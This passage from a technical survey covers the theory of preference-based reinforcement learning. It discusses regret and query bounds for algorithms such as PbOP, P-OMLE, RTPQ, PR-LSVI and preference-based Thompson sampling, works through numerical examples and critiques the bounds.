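The transitions need a different approach. With numerical rewards, learners commonly judge a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state, so the model does not have to get every detail right. When the learner sees only preferences, the rewards are hidden, so it has no estimated values to use as targets. Chen and colleagues instead choose, for each state-action pair, the function of the next state that makes the plausible models disagree most. They use the size of that disagreement as the uncertainty about the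 pair and add it up over the steps of a trajectory.

PbOP then keeps each policy whose estimated probability of winning, plus all the uncertainties, is at least 1/2 against every rival. It runs the most uncertain pair of the policies it has kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most of order

√(d_P H K log N_P) + √(d_T K log N_T),

up to logarithms. Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers. The covering numbers set the width of the version spaces. The eluder dimensions limit how often the learner can still be very uncertain about the pair it chooses. With the logistic link, d_T can be enormous, so the bound can still be very large when comparisons are uninformative.

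For linear classes with p transition features and q preference features, the bound is of order p√(HK) + q√K. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than order p√K + q√K. Apart from logarithmic factors, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √H in the transition term, and they conjecture that a more careful analysis would remove this factor.

Their lower bound comes from a simpler problem, in which each episode ends in success or failure. A preference algorithm can solve this problem if a program supplies the preferences instead of a person. The program chooses a successful trajectory over a failed one, and chooses either with equal probability if both have the same outcome. If the trajectories succeed with probabilities u and v, the program chooses the first in a fraction (1 + u − v)/2 of cases, which is the linear link. A preference algorithm with very low regret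 would therefore solve the success-or-failure problem with very low regret, which Chen and colleagues show is impossible.

PbOP's regret counts lost comparisons instead of lost reward, and with random transitions the two measures can favour different policies. Suppose a safe policy always earns a total of 6, while a risky one earns 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky policy earns only 5.4 on average. But under the logistic link, a person comparing their trajectories would prefer the risky policy's 57% of the time, because a single comparison does not show how badly that policy sometimes fails. If these were the only two policies, PbOP would count the risky one as optimal and lose an average of 0.6 per episode by running it. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this conflict by defining a policy's winning probability in terms of its average score, although that is not how often a person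 would prefer its trajectories.

### From preferences to ordinary rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs special algorithms. They leave an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and add an interface that converts preferences into approximate numerical rewards. The interface first runs a random policy to get a reference trajectory τ₀, and it maintains a set of plausible reward functions, called a version space. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all the functions in this set nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that difference without collecting any comparisons. Otherwise, it collects m comparisons of τ with τ₀, averages the answers and applies the inverse of the link function. For example, if τ wins 73%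 of the comparisons under the logistic link, the estimated reward is about 1. Subtracting r(τ₀) from every trajectory's reward does not change which policy is best.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that this works with any algorithm that tolerates small errors in the rewards. With high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in the same number of episodes as with numerical rewards. The number of queries is of order D²κ²/g², up to logarithms, where D is the eluder dimension of the reward class (with a constant added to each reward function) and g is the size of the errors that the algorithm tolerates. This number does not increase if the algorithm needs more episodes to learn the transitions.

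This may still require a lot of human effort, because the number of repeated comparisons m is of order Dκ²/g². With κ = 5.1 and g = 0.1, the factor κ²/g² is already about 2,600. The repeated answers also have to be independent, which is unlikely if the same person judges the same pair repeatedly. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings that contain several copies of the same items.

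For problems with few states and actions, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with a standard optimistic algorithm that runs quickly. This takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² queries. For a problem the size of RiverSwim with H = 10 and κ = 5.1, this is about 31 queries per episode if constants and logarithms are ignored. These bounds assume that the person compares single state-action pairs by their immediate reward. If the person can only compare whole trajectories, the underlying algorithm has to learn from one number per episode. For this case, they use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, which has to search a version space for the most favourable model.

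They also adapt this method to use comparisons directly. The resulting algorithm, P-OMLE, keeps every combination of reward and transition models whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. It chooses the policy and models with the highest value minus r(τ₀), runs the policy, and has the person compare the new trajectory with τ₀. Without the subtraction, P-OMLE could favor a reward model just because it adds a constant to every trajectory's reward. The number of queries grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the rewards, rather than cubically as it does when the interface uses optimistic maximum likelihood. However, the number also grows with the complexity of the transitions, because P-OMLE uses a comparison in every round.

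The guarantee for the interface covers the quality of the final policy but not the losses during learning. For P-OMLE, Wang and colleagues bound the total loss of the newly chosen policies, and this bound grows as √T for many classes. The result is weaker than the regret bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues, which count the losses of both policies in each round. P-OMLE can store the comparator trajectory τ₀ and reuse it, so the comparator adds no further losses. If the person had to see a fresh comparator trajectory each time, repeatedly running a poor policy to generate it would make the regret grow in proportion to T.

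Wang and colleagues also show why these algorithms need a known link function whose slope is never zero. If the link is unknown, or if the person always picks the better trajectory without error, it may be impossible to identify the best policy. Suppose three trajectories have totals of 0, m and 1, with m in between. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, while another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The first policy is better if m is above 1/2, but error-free answers reveal only the order of the trajectories. Noisy answers can show whether m is above 1/2, because people make more mistakes when two totals are close.

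Assuming a hidden reward also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To allow for cycles, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, and they point out that PbOP also searches for one. If preferences depend only on the final state, the learner can find one efficiently in tabular and linear problems. It runs two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm against each other and rewards each copy when its trajectory wins.

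### The search for the most uncertain pair

Value iteration is fast because a policy's value is a sum of rewards for single steps. The best action in a state then does not depend on how the learner got there. Uncertainty about a pair of policies is not a sum of this kind. For linear features, Wu and Sun write the problem as finding the policies π and π′ that maximise

‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_M, where ‖x‖_M² = xᵀMx.

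The matrix M gives more weight to directions in which the learner has less data.

For example, suppose there is one feature, its value is 0 for π′, and π adds either +1 or −1 at each of two steps. The uncertainty is proportional to the absolute value of the total, so it is largest when the two steps have the same sign and zero when they cancel. The better action at the second step therefore depends on the action at the first. The planner could add the running total to the state, but this does not help if the environment is random, because φ(π) is an average over all outcomes. If a coin flip sends the robot left or right, the best action on the left depends on what the policy would do on the right, although the robot never visits both sides in one episode.

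A partial way around this is to fix a direction v, because maximising v·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) then separates into two ordinary planning problems, one that maximises v·φ(π) and one that minimises v·φ(π′). The learner could try many directions and keep the best result, but with 12 features, one for each state-action pair in RiverSwim, a grid with ten values per feature would have 10¹² directions. Dueling Posterior Sampling avoids this search because it finds each of its two policies by solving an ordinary planning problem with sampled rewards.

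The search also has to stay within the set of surviving policies, which can be exponentially large even in tabular problems. Storing one bit for each of the 2⁶⁰ deterministic memoryless policies in ten-step RiverSwim would take about 144 petabytes. If policies can use the whole history, there are about 5.6 billion histories, so the number of policies is 2 to the power of 5.6 billion. The learner could store only the rule that defines the set, but checking a single policy against that rule would mean considering every rival policy, which dynamic programming cannot do either.

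According to Wu and Sun, optimistic methods that maintain a version space of whole-trajectory rewards need time that grows at least exponentially with episode length to search it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues add that this is true even in tabular problems. These obstacles apply to the known methods and do not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible.

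Dropping regret as the objective does not necessarily remove the computational burden. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that theoretical work on regret fails to capture most practical uses of preference feedback. But Wu and Sun report that the method of Zhan and colleagues still relies on a search for the most uncertain pair. It uses optimal design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative experiments. For linear problems, Wu and Sun instead add random noise to the estimates, so that they can plan with value iteration.

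### A bound for Q-learning

*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a √T regret bound for preference-based learning with general function approximation, using an algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ). Q-learning methods estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a state, usually without a model of the transitions. The bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which is meant to capture both whole-trajectory feedback and pairwise comparisons.

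In a linear Markov decision process, where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, this dimension is of order dH. The regret is then at most of order

dH√T × max(H^(3/2), κ),

up to logarithms. Mao and colleagues write 1/κ where this formula has κ, so their κ is presumably the smallest slope itself. With ten-step episodes, H^(3/2) is about 32. Under the logistic link, the episode length therefore determines the maximum if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, but κ dominates if they range from 0 to 10. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards, but their bound supports this only when κ is modest.

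RTPQ is described as simple and provably efficient. In this literature, "efficient" often refers to the amount of data an algorithm needs, not its running time. PbOP, for example, needs relatively little data but is computationally intractable. A good regret bound for RTPQ therefore doesn't show that it avoids the computationally demanding searches.

Asking more people is another way to get more information from each round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives bounds for several sources of preferences, also in terms of eluder dimensions and covering numbers. Extra sources do not make the transitions easier to learn, because they all label the same trajectories.

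### Using a confidence bound without computing it

Posterior sampling can benefit from these confidence bounds without the searches, because Russo and Van Roy's identity for single actions also works for comparisons between policies. Suppose the learner chooses the comparator π′ using only earlier data, or by a separate random draw. Let D(π) = V(π) − V(π′) be the true difference in value between a policy and the comparator, and let U(π) be any upper bound on D(π) computed from the data and π′. As before, probability matching gives U(πₜ) and U(π★) the same average, so the expected loss of the new policy is

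E[V(π★) − V(πₜ)] = E[D(π★) − D(πₜ)]
= E[D(π★) − U(π★)] + E[U(πₜ) − D(πₜ)].

For a valid U, the term with π★ is close to zero or negative, as with single actions. The term with πₜ is the amount by which U overestimates the difference between πₜ and π′, the two policies whose trajectories the person compares. So the loss is at most the uncertainty about the compared pair, as it was for the optimistic algorithms, but here the learner does not have to search for the most uncertain pair.

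U could come from a version space like PbOP's, and the final bound would then contain the same kinds of eluder dimensions and covering numbers. U appears only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it. If π′ is the new policy from the previous round, the proof has already counted its losses, so including both policies roughly doubles the bound.

However, the argument bounds only Bayesian regret and requires the learner to sample from the exact posterior, whereas the bounds for PbOP and for Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm hold for every problem in the class. Planning is also easy only if rewards are assigned to single steps. If the person cares whether the robot closed every door that it opened, the learner must search over policies with memory even after sampling a reward function. The posterior may also be hard to sample from. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) describes both sampling from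 complicated posteriors and optimising over version spaces as serious practical obstacles for general function classes.

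## Wu and Sun's randomized algorithm for linear problems

For linear problems, Wu and Sun add random noise to estimates to get both a finite-time regret bound, which Dueling Posterior Sampling lacks, and a fast running time, which most of the optimistic algorithms lack. They describe their algorithm, Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), as the first, even for problems with few states and actions, to learn from preferences in polynomial time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T. It also decides in each round whether a comparison is worth asking for.

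### Linear Markov decision processes

In a linear Markov decision process, the reward of a state-action pair is θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is its list of d known features and the weights θ are unknown. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′),

where μ(s′) is an unknown list of d numbers for each possible next state. Wu and Sun assume that θ has length at most B. They also assume that φ(τ), the sum of the features along a trajectory τ, has length at most 1.

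Because the transitions are linear, the learner doesn't have to estimate a full transition model. Let V(s′) be any guess at the future reward from the next state. Its average over next states is φ(s, a)·w, where w is the sum of μ(s′)V(s′) over all s′. So expected future reward is linear in the features for any V, and the learner only has to estimate the d numbers in w, even if there are infinitely many states.

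A problem with S states and A actions fits this description if each state-action pair gets its own feature, so d = SA, or 12 for RiverSwim. The vector of visit counts for an H-step trajectory can have norm H, so the features must be divided by H, and B grows by the same factor. If rewards can be as large as 1, B is about 35 for ten-step RiverSwim. Dividing the features also multiplies μ by H, which Wu and Sun do not mention, so their bound may be slightly too small for tabular problems.

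### One round of PR-LSVI

The learner first fits the reward weights to its past comparisons by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate θ̂. With the logistic link the log-likelihood is concave, so standard convex optimization finds θ̂ in polynomial time. Next, the learner draws noisy weights θ̄ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²Σ⁻¹, where

Σ = λI + Σ xxᵀ and x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′).

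The sum on the right runs over the past rounds in which the learner asked for a preference. The noise is small in directions that many comparisons have covered and large in the others. Dueling Posterior Sampling draws its rewards from a distribution of the same form.

The learner then works backwards from the last step, as in value iteration. For step h, it looks at the state-action pairs that its new policies visited at that step in earlier rounds, and at the states that came next. It regresses its current values for those next states on the features of the pairs, and adds fresh normal noise to the regression weights. The noise has covariance σ_P²Σₕ⁻¹, where the matrix Σₕ is built like Σ, but from the features of single state-action pairs visited at step h. The value of taking action a in state s at step h is

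Qₕ(s, a) = θ̄·φ(s, a) + ωₕ(s, a),

where ωₕ is the noisy estimate of the reward still to come. The highest Qₕ over the actions becomes the value of the state, which the learner uses in the regression for step h − 1. It needs values only for states it has already visited, so it never has to list them all.

The new policy takes the action with the highest Qₕ in every state, and the comparator is the new policy from the previous round. The learner runs both policies and asks for a preference if it is uncertain enough about the pair of trajectories. If it doesn't ask, Σ stays the same, but the new trajectory still improves the estimates of future reward.

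The algorithm is least-squares value iteration with added noise and with preferences in place of numerical rewards. Osband and colleagues introduced the randomized version (RLSVI) for numerical rewards in 2016, and Zanette and colleagues proved a worst-case regret bound for it in 2020.

### Truncating uncertain values

The noise in the future values can be very large where data are scarce. Wu and Sun set σ_P to about d²H^(3/2)γ, ignoring logarithms, where γ = √(κ + B²) measures how hard the rewards are to estimate. With d = H = 10, this is about 3,200γ, although a trajectory's total reward is at most 10. The noise can also build up, because the noisy values at one step are used in the regression for the step before.

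PR-LSVI therefore sets ωₕ for each pair according to the uncertainty about that pair, measured by the norm √(φᵀΣₕ⁻¹φ). If the norm is above an upper threshold α_U, ωₕ is H − h, the largest reward that the remaining steps could give. If the norm is below a lower threshold α_L = α_U/2, ωₕ is the noisy estimate. Between the thresholds, PR-LSVI blends the two so that ωₕ changes continuously. This method, which comes from Zanette and colleagues' work on RLSVI, makes PR-LSVI partly optimistic because it gives highly uncertain pairs the largest possible future value.

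Truncation depends only on past data and not on the random draw, so the noise stays symmetric around the estimate wherever the learner uses it. Clipping every noisy value to the possible range would be simpler, but it would cut off some of the high draws that make the learner explore, and the noise would no longer be symmetric.

The thresholds in the theorem are very strict. For d = H = 10, α_U is 1/(10,000γ). In a tabular problem, the norm of a pair is about 1/√n after n visits at that step, so it falls below α_U only after roughly 100 million × γ² visits. Until then, the learner gives every action the same future value and chooses between actions using only their sampled immediate rewards. Running PR-LSVI on a real problem would require much looser thresholds, which the theorem does not cover.

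### Noise that adds up over steps

Preferences compare whole trajectories, so the learner's uncertainty is about the rewards of whole trajectories, but value iteration needs a reward for each step. PR-LSVI handles both by sampling a single weight vector θ̄, which gives each step the reward θ̄·φ(s, a). These rewards add up to the trajectory's sampled reward, θ̄·φ(τ).

An optimistic bonus based on the norm of φ(τ) − φ(τ′) does not split this way, so the optimistic algorithms had to search over pairs of policies.

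If the learner gave each step its own bonus, those bonuses might never shrink to zero. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, a robot opened a door and walked through it in one trajectory and did nothing in the other. Suppose also that opening the door and walking through it have one feature each, doing nothing has features of zero, and λ = 1, leaving out the rescaling. The norm for the whole trajectory is √(2/201), or about 0.10, so its total reward is well known. The norm for each step is still 0.71, because no comparison has separated the two steps. The two bonuses would add up to 1.42, about 14 times the uncertainty about the trajectory. Further comparisons of the same kind would hardly reduce them, so the robot would keep receiving a large bonus for a trajectory from which it had almost nothing left to learn.

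With normal noise, the sampled reward of each step also has a large standard deviation, 0.71σ. But the errors in the two steps' rewards have a correlation of −0.99 and nearly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.10σ.

### Noise without a prior

Like Thompson sampling, PR-LSVI explores through random draws, but it has no prior or posterior. It draws from a distribution centred on a maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width set by a bound on the estimate's error. It also draws weights for future values, whereas Dueling Posterior Sampling draws a full set of transition probabilities.

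The advantage is a worst-case regret bound that needs no prior, but the learner has to know κ, B and the number of rounds in advance to set the widths. The noise also has to be wide, so Wu and Sun choose σ of order γ√d, which makes the noise in any direction at least as large as the likely error. Only the component that favours the best policy is needed, but a random draw has components in all d directions. Its length is therefore about √d times the error it has to overcome, which adds a factor of √d to the regret. An optimistic bonus avoids this extra factor because its optimism does not depend on the direction of a random draw.

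### Why the comparator must not depend on the noise

Since comparisons only reveal differences, the proof works with the lead of one policy over another. Let V̄ be the learner's noisy value for the new policy, and let Ṽ be the value of the comparator under the sampled rewards and the true transitions. The new policy's loss is

V(π★) − V(πₜ) = [(V(π★) − V(π′ₜ)) − (V̄ − Ṽ)] + [(V̄ − Ṽ) − (V(πₜ) − V(π′ₜ))].

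The first bracket is zero or negative whenever the draw is optimistic, meaning that the new policy's sampled lead over the comparator is at least as large as the best policy's true lead. The second bracket is how much the learner overestimates the new policy's lead. It shrinks as the learner compares more pairs and sees more transitions.

An optimistic algorithm guarantees this in every round, but PR-LSVI achieves it only by chance. Suppose that the estimated rewards make the best policy's lead 0.2 too small. Wu and Sun set σ so that the noise on this lead has a standard deviation of at least 0.2 whenever an error of that size is likely. The noise then corrects the error with probability at least 16%, the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by one standard deviation. The same applies to errors in the estimated future values, which receive independent noise. Both draws are therefore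 favourable with probability at least 0.16², or about one round in 40. This is enough for a √T bound, because the proof can bound the losses in the other rounds using the spread of the noise, at the expense of a factor of about 40.

The 16% figure depends on the comparator being fixed before the draw, because only in that case is the noise on the lead symmetric around zero. If the learner chose the comparator using the same noisy rewards, it would tend to pick a policy whose rewards the noise had raised. Ṽ would then be too high on average, and the sampled lead too small. In the extreme case where the new policy is also the comparator, the reward noise cancels completely.

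A fixed comparator would satisfy this condition, but a poor one would make the regret grow in proportion to T. A second independent draw, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling, would also satisfy it, but the learner would have to plan twice in every round. Using the previous round's policy as the comparator needs no extra planning and only roughly doubles the regret.

Comparing two consecutive policies teaches the learner very little if they are almost the same. But while the learner keeps repeating a poor policy, its uncertainty about how much better other policies are does not shrink. Eventually one of them looks so much better in a random draw that the learner tries it and then compares it with the old policy.

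Wu and Sun suggest that practitioners should also compare the latest policy with an older one. They contrast this with Christiano and colleagues (2017), who drew both trajectories from the same policy, so the two could become very similar as the policy became more deterministic. The suggestion is plausible, but Wu and Sun support it only with theory and report no experiments.

### When to ask for a preference

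After running the two policies, the learner considers how much two independent draws of the reward weights, θ₀ and θ₁, would disagree about the trajectories. It asks for a preference only if the average disagreement,

E|x·(θ₀ − θ₁)|,

is above a threshold ε. Wu and Sun's algorithm for general function classes uses the same rule with draws from a posterior.

In the linear case, the average has a simple formula. Let u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) be the uncertainty norm of the difference between the trajectories. Each draw gives x·θ a variance of σ²u², so the difference between two independent draws is normal with mean zero and variance 2σ²u². The average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The average disagreement is therefore

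√2 σu × √(2/π) = 2σu/√π, or about 1.13σu.

Wu and Sun propose estimating the average by drawing many reward models, but with this formula the learner can compute it directly.

Suppose there is one feature, σ = λ = 1, and the two trajectories always differ by x = 1. After n queries, Σ = 1 + n, so u = 1/√(1 + n).

| Queries so far | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.128 |
| 10 | 0.340 |
| 100 | 0.112 |
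| 127 | 0.0997 |
| 509 | 0.04996 |

The learner makes 127 queries before stopping with a threshold of 0.1, and 509 with a threshold of 0.05. Halving the threshold roughly quadruples the number of queries because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

These counts do not depend on the person's answers, because Σ records only which pairs the person compared. A comparison on the flat part of the logistic curve, where answers are less informative, reduces the learner's measured uncertainty as much as one on the steep part. The algorithm allows for this by making σ large enough for the worst case, which can greatly increase the number of queries. With one feature, the theory requires σ² to be about κ + B², ignoring constants and logarithms. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and B = 1, the algorithm then makes about 775 queries at a threshold of 0.1, instead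 of 127. If totals can reach 10 and B = 10, it makes about 2.8 million.

### The regret bound

Wu and Sun's main theorem for PR-LSVI sets λ = 1, σ of order γ√d, σ_P of order d²H^(3/2)γ and α_U = 1/(d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most of order

εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

and the number of queries is at most of order

d⁴γ⁴/ε²,

up to logarithms in both cases.

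The first term is the loss from skipped questions. The learner skips a pair only if the average disagreement is at most ε, so each skipped question adds at most about ε√d. The second term is the usual loss from learning the rewards and transitions. The third comes mainly from steps where the learner truncated a value, and it depends on T only through logarithmic factors.

The dependence on κ may be worse than the theorem states. If two reward models differ by Δ on a pair of trajectories, their preference probabilities differ by at least Δ/κ, so the squared difference is at least Δ²/κ², but the proof uses Δ²/κ. As written, the argument seems to support only γ = √(κ² + B²). With κ = 22,000, this correction would raise γ from about 150 to about 22,000. For the logistic link, the stated version can probably still be proved with a different measure of distance between probabilities. Answers on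 the flat part of the curve are nearly certain and so contain little noise, and the different measure would account for this. Other link functions may need the larger value.

The bound on queries, on the other hand, looks looser than necessary. By the exact formula, the learner queries only if u² is greater than πε²/(4σ²). A standard lemma, which Wu and Sun also use, limits the sum of u² over all queries to order d log T, with each u² capped at 1. Dividing this limit by the threshold gives a bound of order dσ²/ε², or d²γ²/ε², which is smaller than theirs by a factor of d²γ² but depends on ε in the same way.

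### Trading regret for queries

A smaller threshold means less regret but more questions. To see how the two are related, Wu and Sun set ε = T^(−β) for some β up to 1/2 and ignore everything except T. The regret is then of order T^(1−β) and the number of queries of order T^(2β). For a million rounds, this gives:

| β | Threshold ε | Order of regret | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
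| 1/4 | 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

So the learner can have √T regret if it asks in nearly every round. If it asks in only one round in a thousand, its regret is about 32 times higher.

No algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff in T for every problem. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, which Wu and Sun co-wrote. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem. Any algorithm that guarantees expected regret of order T^(1−β), for some β > 0, must also make at least order T^(2β) queries on average for some problem. The result is for contextual dueling bandits, where the learner sees some information about the situation and compares two single actions. This is a special case of a linear problem with one-step episodes,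 so the limit also applies to PR-LSVI.

A simple case shows where the exponents come from. Suppose one of two actions is better by T^(−β). Finding out which takes about T^(2β) comparisons, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A learner that asks for far fewer comparisons is close to guessing. If it guesses wrong, it loses T^(−β) in each of T rounds, or T^(1−β) in total.

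But the hard problems in this argument have very small differences, and easier problems need fewer queries. Sekhari and colleagues also give an algorithm for contextual bandits that makes at most order min(T, D²/Δ²) queries, where D is the eluder dimension and Δ is the smallest margin by which people prefer the best action to any other. If this margin is large, the number of queries stops growing with T, and the user does not need to know the margin in advance. PR-LSVI has no comparable guarantee, because its user has to choose ε beforehand.

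### The size of the other factors

The tradeoff is optimal only in T. With d = H = 10, the second term of the regret bound is about 316,000γ√T and the third is 10¹⁴γ³. Each of the two policies can earn at most 10 per episode, so the regret can't exceed 20 per round, or 20T in total. Even if γ were 1, which is smaller than the logistic link allows, the bound would be larger than 20T for the first five trillion rounds.

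Most of the third term seems to come from the proof rather than from the problem. The proof allows for about d⁶H⁴γ² truncated steps, which is 10¹⁰γ² in this example. It counts a possible error of about 10,000γ for each step, although the loss over a whole episode is at most 10. A more careful count would probably reduce the term considerably. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H can be loose and leave improvements to future work.

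The second term is also proportional to d³, where d is the number of features, whereas the bounds for the optimistic algorithms of Pacchiano and colleagues (for known transitions) and of Mao and colleagues are proportional to d. With d = H = 10 and κ no larger than about 32, Mao and colleagues' 2026 bound is of order 3,200√T, at most a hundredth of the second term for PR-LSVI, although their algorithm may run more slowly.

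## Wu and Sun's Thompson sampling algorithm for general function classes

PR-LSVI only works if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For more general classes, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), which draws from posterior distributions instead of adding noise to estimates. Unlike the theorem for Dueling Posterior Sampling, the guarantee for PbTS applies after any number of rounds and is not limited to tabular problems. But it bounds only Bayesian regret, which is averaged over the prior, whereas the bound for PR-LSVI holds for every linear problem.

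### One round of PbTS

The learner starts with a class of candidate reward functions, a class of candidate transition models, and a prior over each. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the posterior over transitions with the observed state changes, and the posterior over rewards with the person's answers.
2. Draw one transition model and, separately, one reward function.
3. Use a planning oracle to compute the best policy for the two together.
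4. Run this policy for one episode, and run the comparator, which is the new policy from the previous round, for another.
5. Ask for a preference if reward functions drawn from the posterior disagree enough about the two trajectories.

The posterior weight of a reward function r is its prior weight times the probability it gives to each past answer, Φ(r(preferred trajectory) − r(other trajectory)). Rounds without a question leave these weights unchanged. The learner updates the transition posterior in the same way from observed next states, so it keeps learning about transitions even when it does not ask a question.

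The test in step 5 uses two independent draws, r and r′, from the reward posterior. The learner asks if the average of

|[r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r′(τ) − r′(τ′)]|

is above a threshold ε. This is the same rule as in PR-LSVI, with the posterior in place of a normal distribution. The learner can estimate the average from many pairs of draws. It only has to add up the rewards along two known trajectories, so the test needs no extra planning.

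### When the learner stops asking

In the earlier example with trajectories x and y, let p be the posterior probability of "x-better", the hypothesis that puts x ahead by 1. The other hypothesis puts x behind by 1. Two draws from the posterior give different hypotheses with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case they differ by 2, so the expected disagreement is 4p(1 − p).

| Preferences for x, with none for y | p | Expected disagreement |
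|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the learner stops asking once one trajectory has won four more comparisons than the other, which takes at least four comparisons and about eight on average. A threshold of 0.01 requires a lead of six, and 0.001 a lead of nine. These numbers grow much more slowly than PR-LSVI's query count, which roughly quadruples when the threshold is halved. With only two hypotheses, every answer multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. PR-LSVI allows a continuum of rewards, so there are always smaller differences between rewards to resolve.

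If both policies are X, the disagreement is zero, so the learner does not ask the person to compare x with itself. It asks only when its policy has changed since the previous round, which becomes rare as p approaches 1.

After the last question, the posterior stays fixed. The learner still draws y-better 1.8% of the time but no longer learns anything from it. Each policy has an expected loss of 2p(1 − p), or 0.035 per round, compared with 0.018 for always choosing X. In this example, the learner would do better to stop sampling when it stops asking questions. In larger problems, it may still need to sample to learn the transitions or find new pairs worth comparing.

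The test measures disagreement about the size of a reward difference, even when the size does not affect the choice of policy. Suppose the best policy produces a lucky or an unlucky trajectory at random, and two equally likely hypotheses put the reward difference between the two at 9 or 10. If the same policy is best under both hypotheses, learning which is right has no practical value. But the expected disagreement is 0.5, and telling 9 from 10 takes thousands of comparisons with the logistic link. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner could request all of them without ever changing its policy.

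### The regret and query bounds

Wu and Sun prove that the Bayesian regret of PbTS is at most of order

Tε + H² D_P √(T log N_P) + κ D_R √(T log N_R),

and that the expected number of queries is at most of order

min{ κ D₁ √(T log N_R) / ε, κ² D₂ log N_R / ε² },

up to logarithmic factors in both cases. Here D_P and D_R are ℓ₁ eluder dimensions at precision 1/T, the first for the transition class and the second for the class of reward differences. D₁ and D₂ are the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ eluder dimensions of the reward differences at precision ε/2, where ℓ₂ is the version that adds squared differences. N_P and N_R are bracketing numbers for the same two classes.

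The first term of the regret bound covers rounds in which the learner does not ask. The second is the loss from learning the transitions. It has one factor of H because errors add up over H steps, and another because a wrong prediction of the next state can change the remaining reward by up to H. The third term is the loss from learning the rewards, and it is the only one that contains κ.

For a problem with S states and A actions, D_P is at most SA, because two models that agree closely on a state-action pair will still agree closely when the learner sees it again. The logarithm of N_P is of order S²A, so the transition term is of order H²S²A^(3/2)√T. For RiverSwim with ten-step episodes, this is about 10,000√T. Two policies can together lose at most 20 per round, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for roughly the first 260,000 rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

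The bracketing number N_P uses a precision of 1/(HTS), so it depends on the number of states S even if the transition model has few parameters. The proof has to control the total error over all next states, so if a bracket is only known to be narrow at each next state separately, its width must be divided by S. For a linear class with d parameters, log N_P is then of order d log(HTS). The dependence on S has little effect with a thousand states, but there are 256^7056 greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The logarithm of this number is about 39,000, which would multiply the transition term by about 200. With continuous states, the volume of the state space replaces S, so the bound is infinite if the volume is. The dependence on S may be avoidable. For example, if the model is a weighted mixture of d known models, brackets measured by their total width over all next states need not get narrower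 as S grows.

### Two ways of adding up disagreements

The theorem measures the complexity of the transition class on single state-action pairs, because the learner sees every state change. It measures the complexity of the reward class on pairs of whole trajectories, but credit assignment remains a problem. In the earlier door example, a trajectory in which the robot opens the door and turns away is a new input, and the remaining reward functions can disagree on it. The eluder dimension of the reward differences counts such inputs.

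The ℓ₁ dimension can be smaller than the ℓ₂ dimension because many small disagreements add up faster in the ℓ₁ version. Suppose two functions differ by 0.1 on each of 50 earlier inputs and by 0.8 on a new one. The squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to 0.5, whose square root is 0.71. At a precision of 0.75, the ℓ₂ version counts the new input as a surprise, because 0.71 is below the precision and 0.8 is above it. The absolute differences on the earlier inputs sum to 5, so in the ℓ₁ version these two functions have already disagreed too much for the new input to count.

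But the statistical estimates behind the theorem control squared errors, and converting them to absolute errors adds a factor of √T. This is why the query bound has two alternatives. Suppose T is a million and ε = T^(−1/4), or about 0.03. If we ignore everything except T and the eluder dimensions, the alternatives are about 32,000 D₁ and 1,000 D₂. The ℓ₁ version is better only if D₁ is less than a thirty-second of D₂. With ε = T^(−β), the second alternative gives order T^(2β) queries, which matches the lower bound for contextual bandits. Wu and Sun leave open whether a single bound can combine this rate with the smaller dimension.

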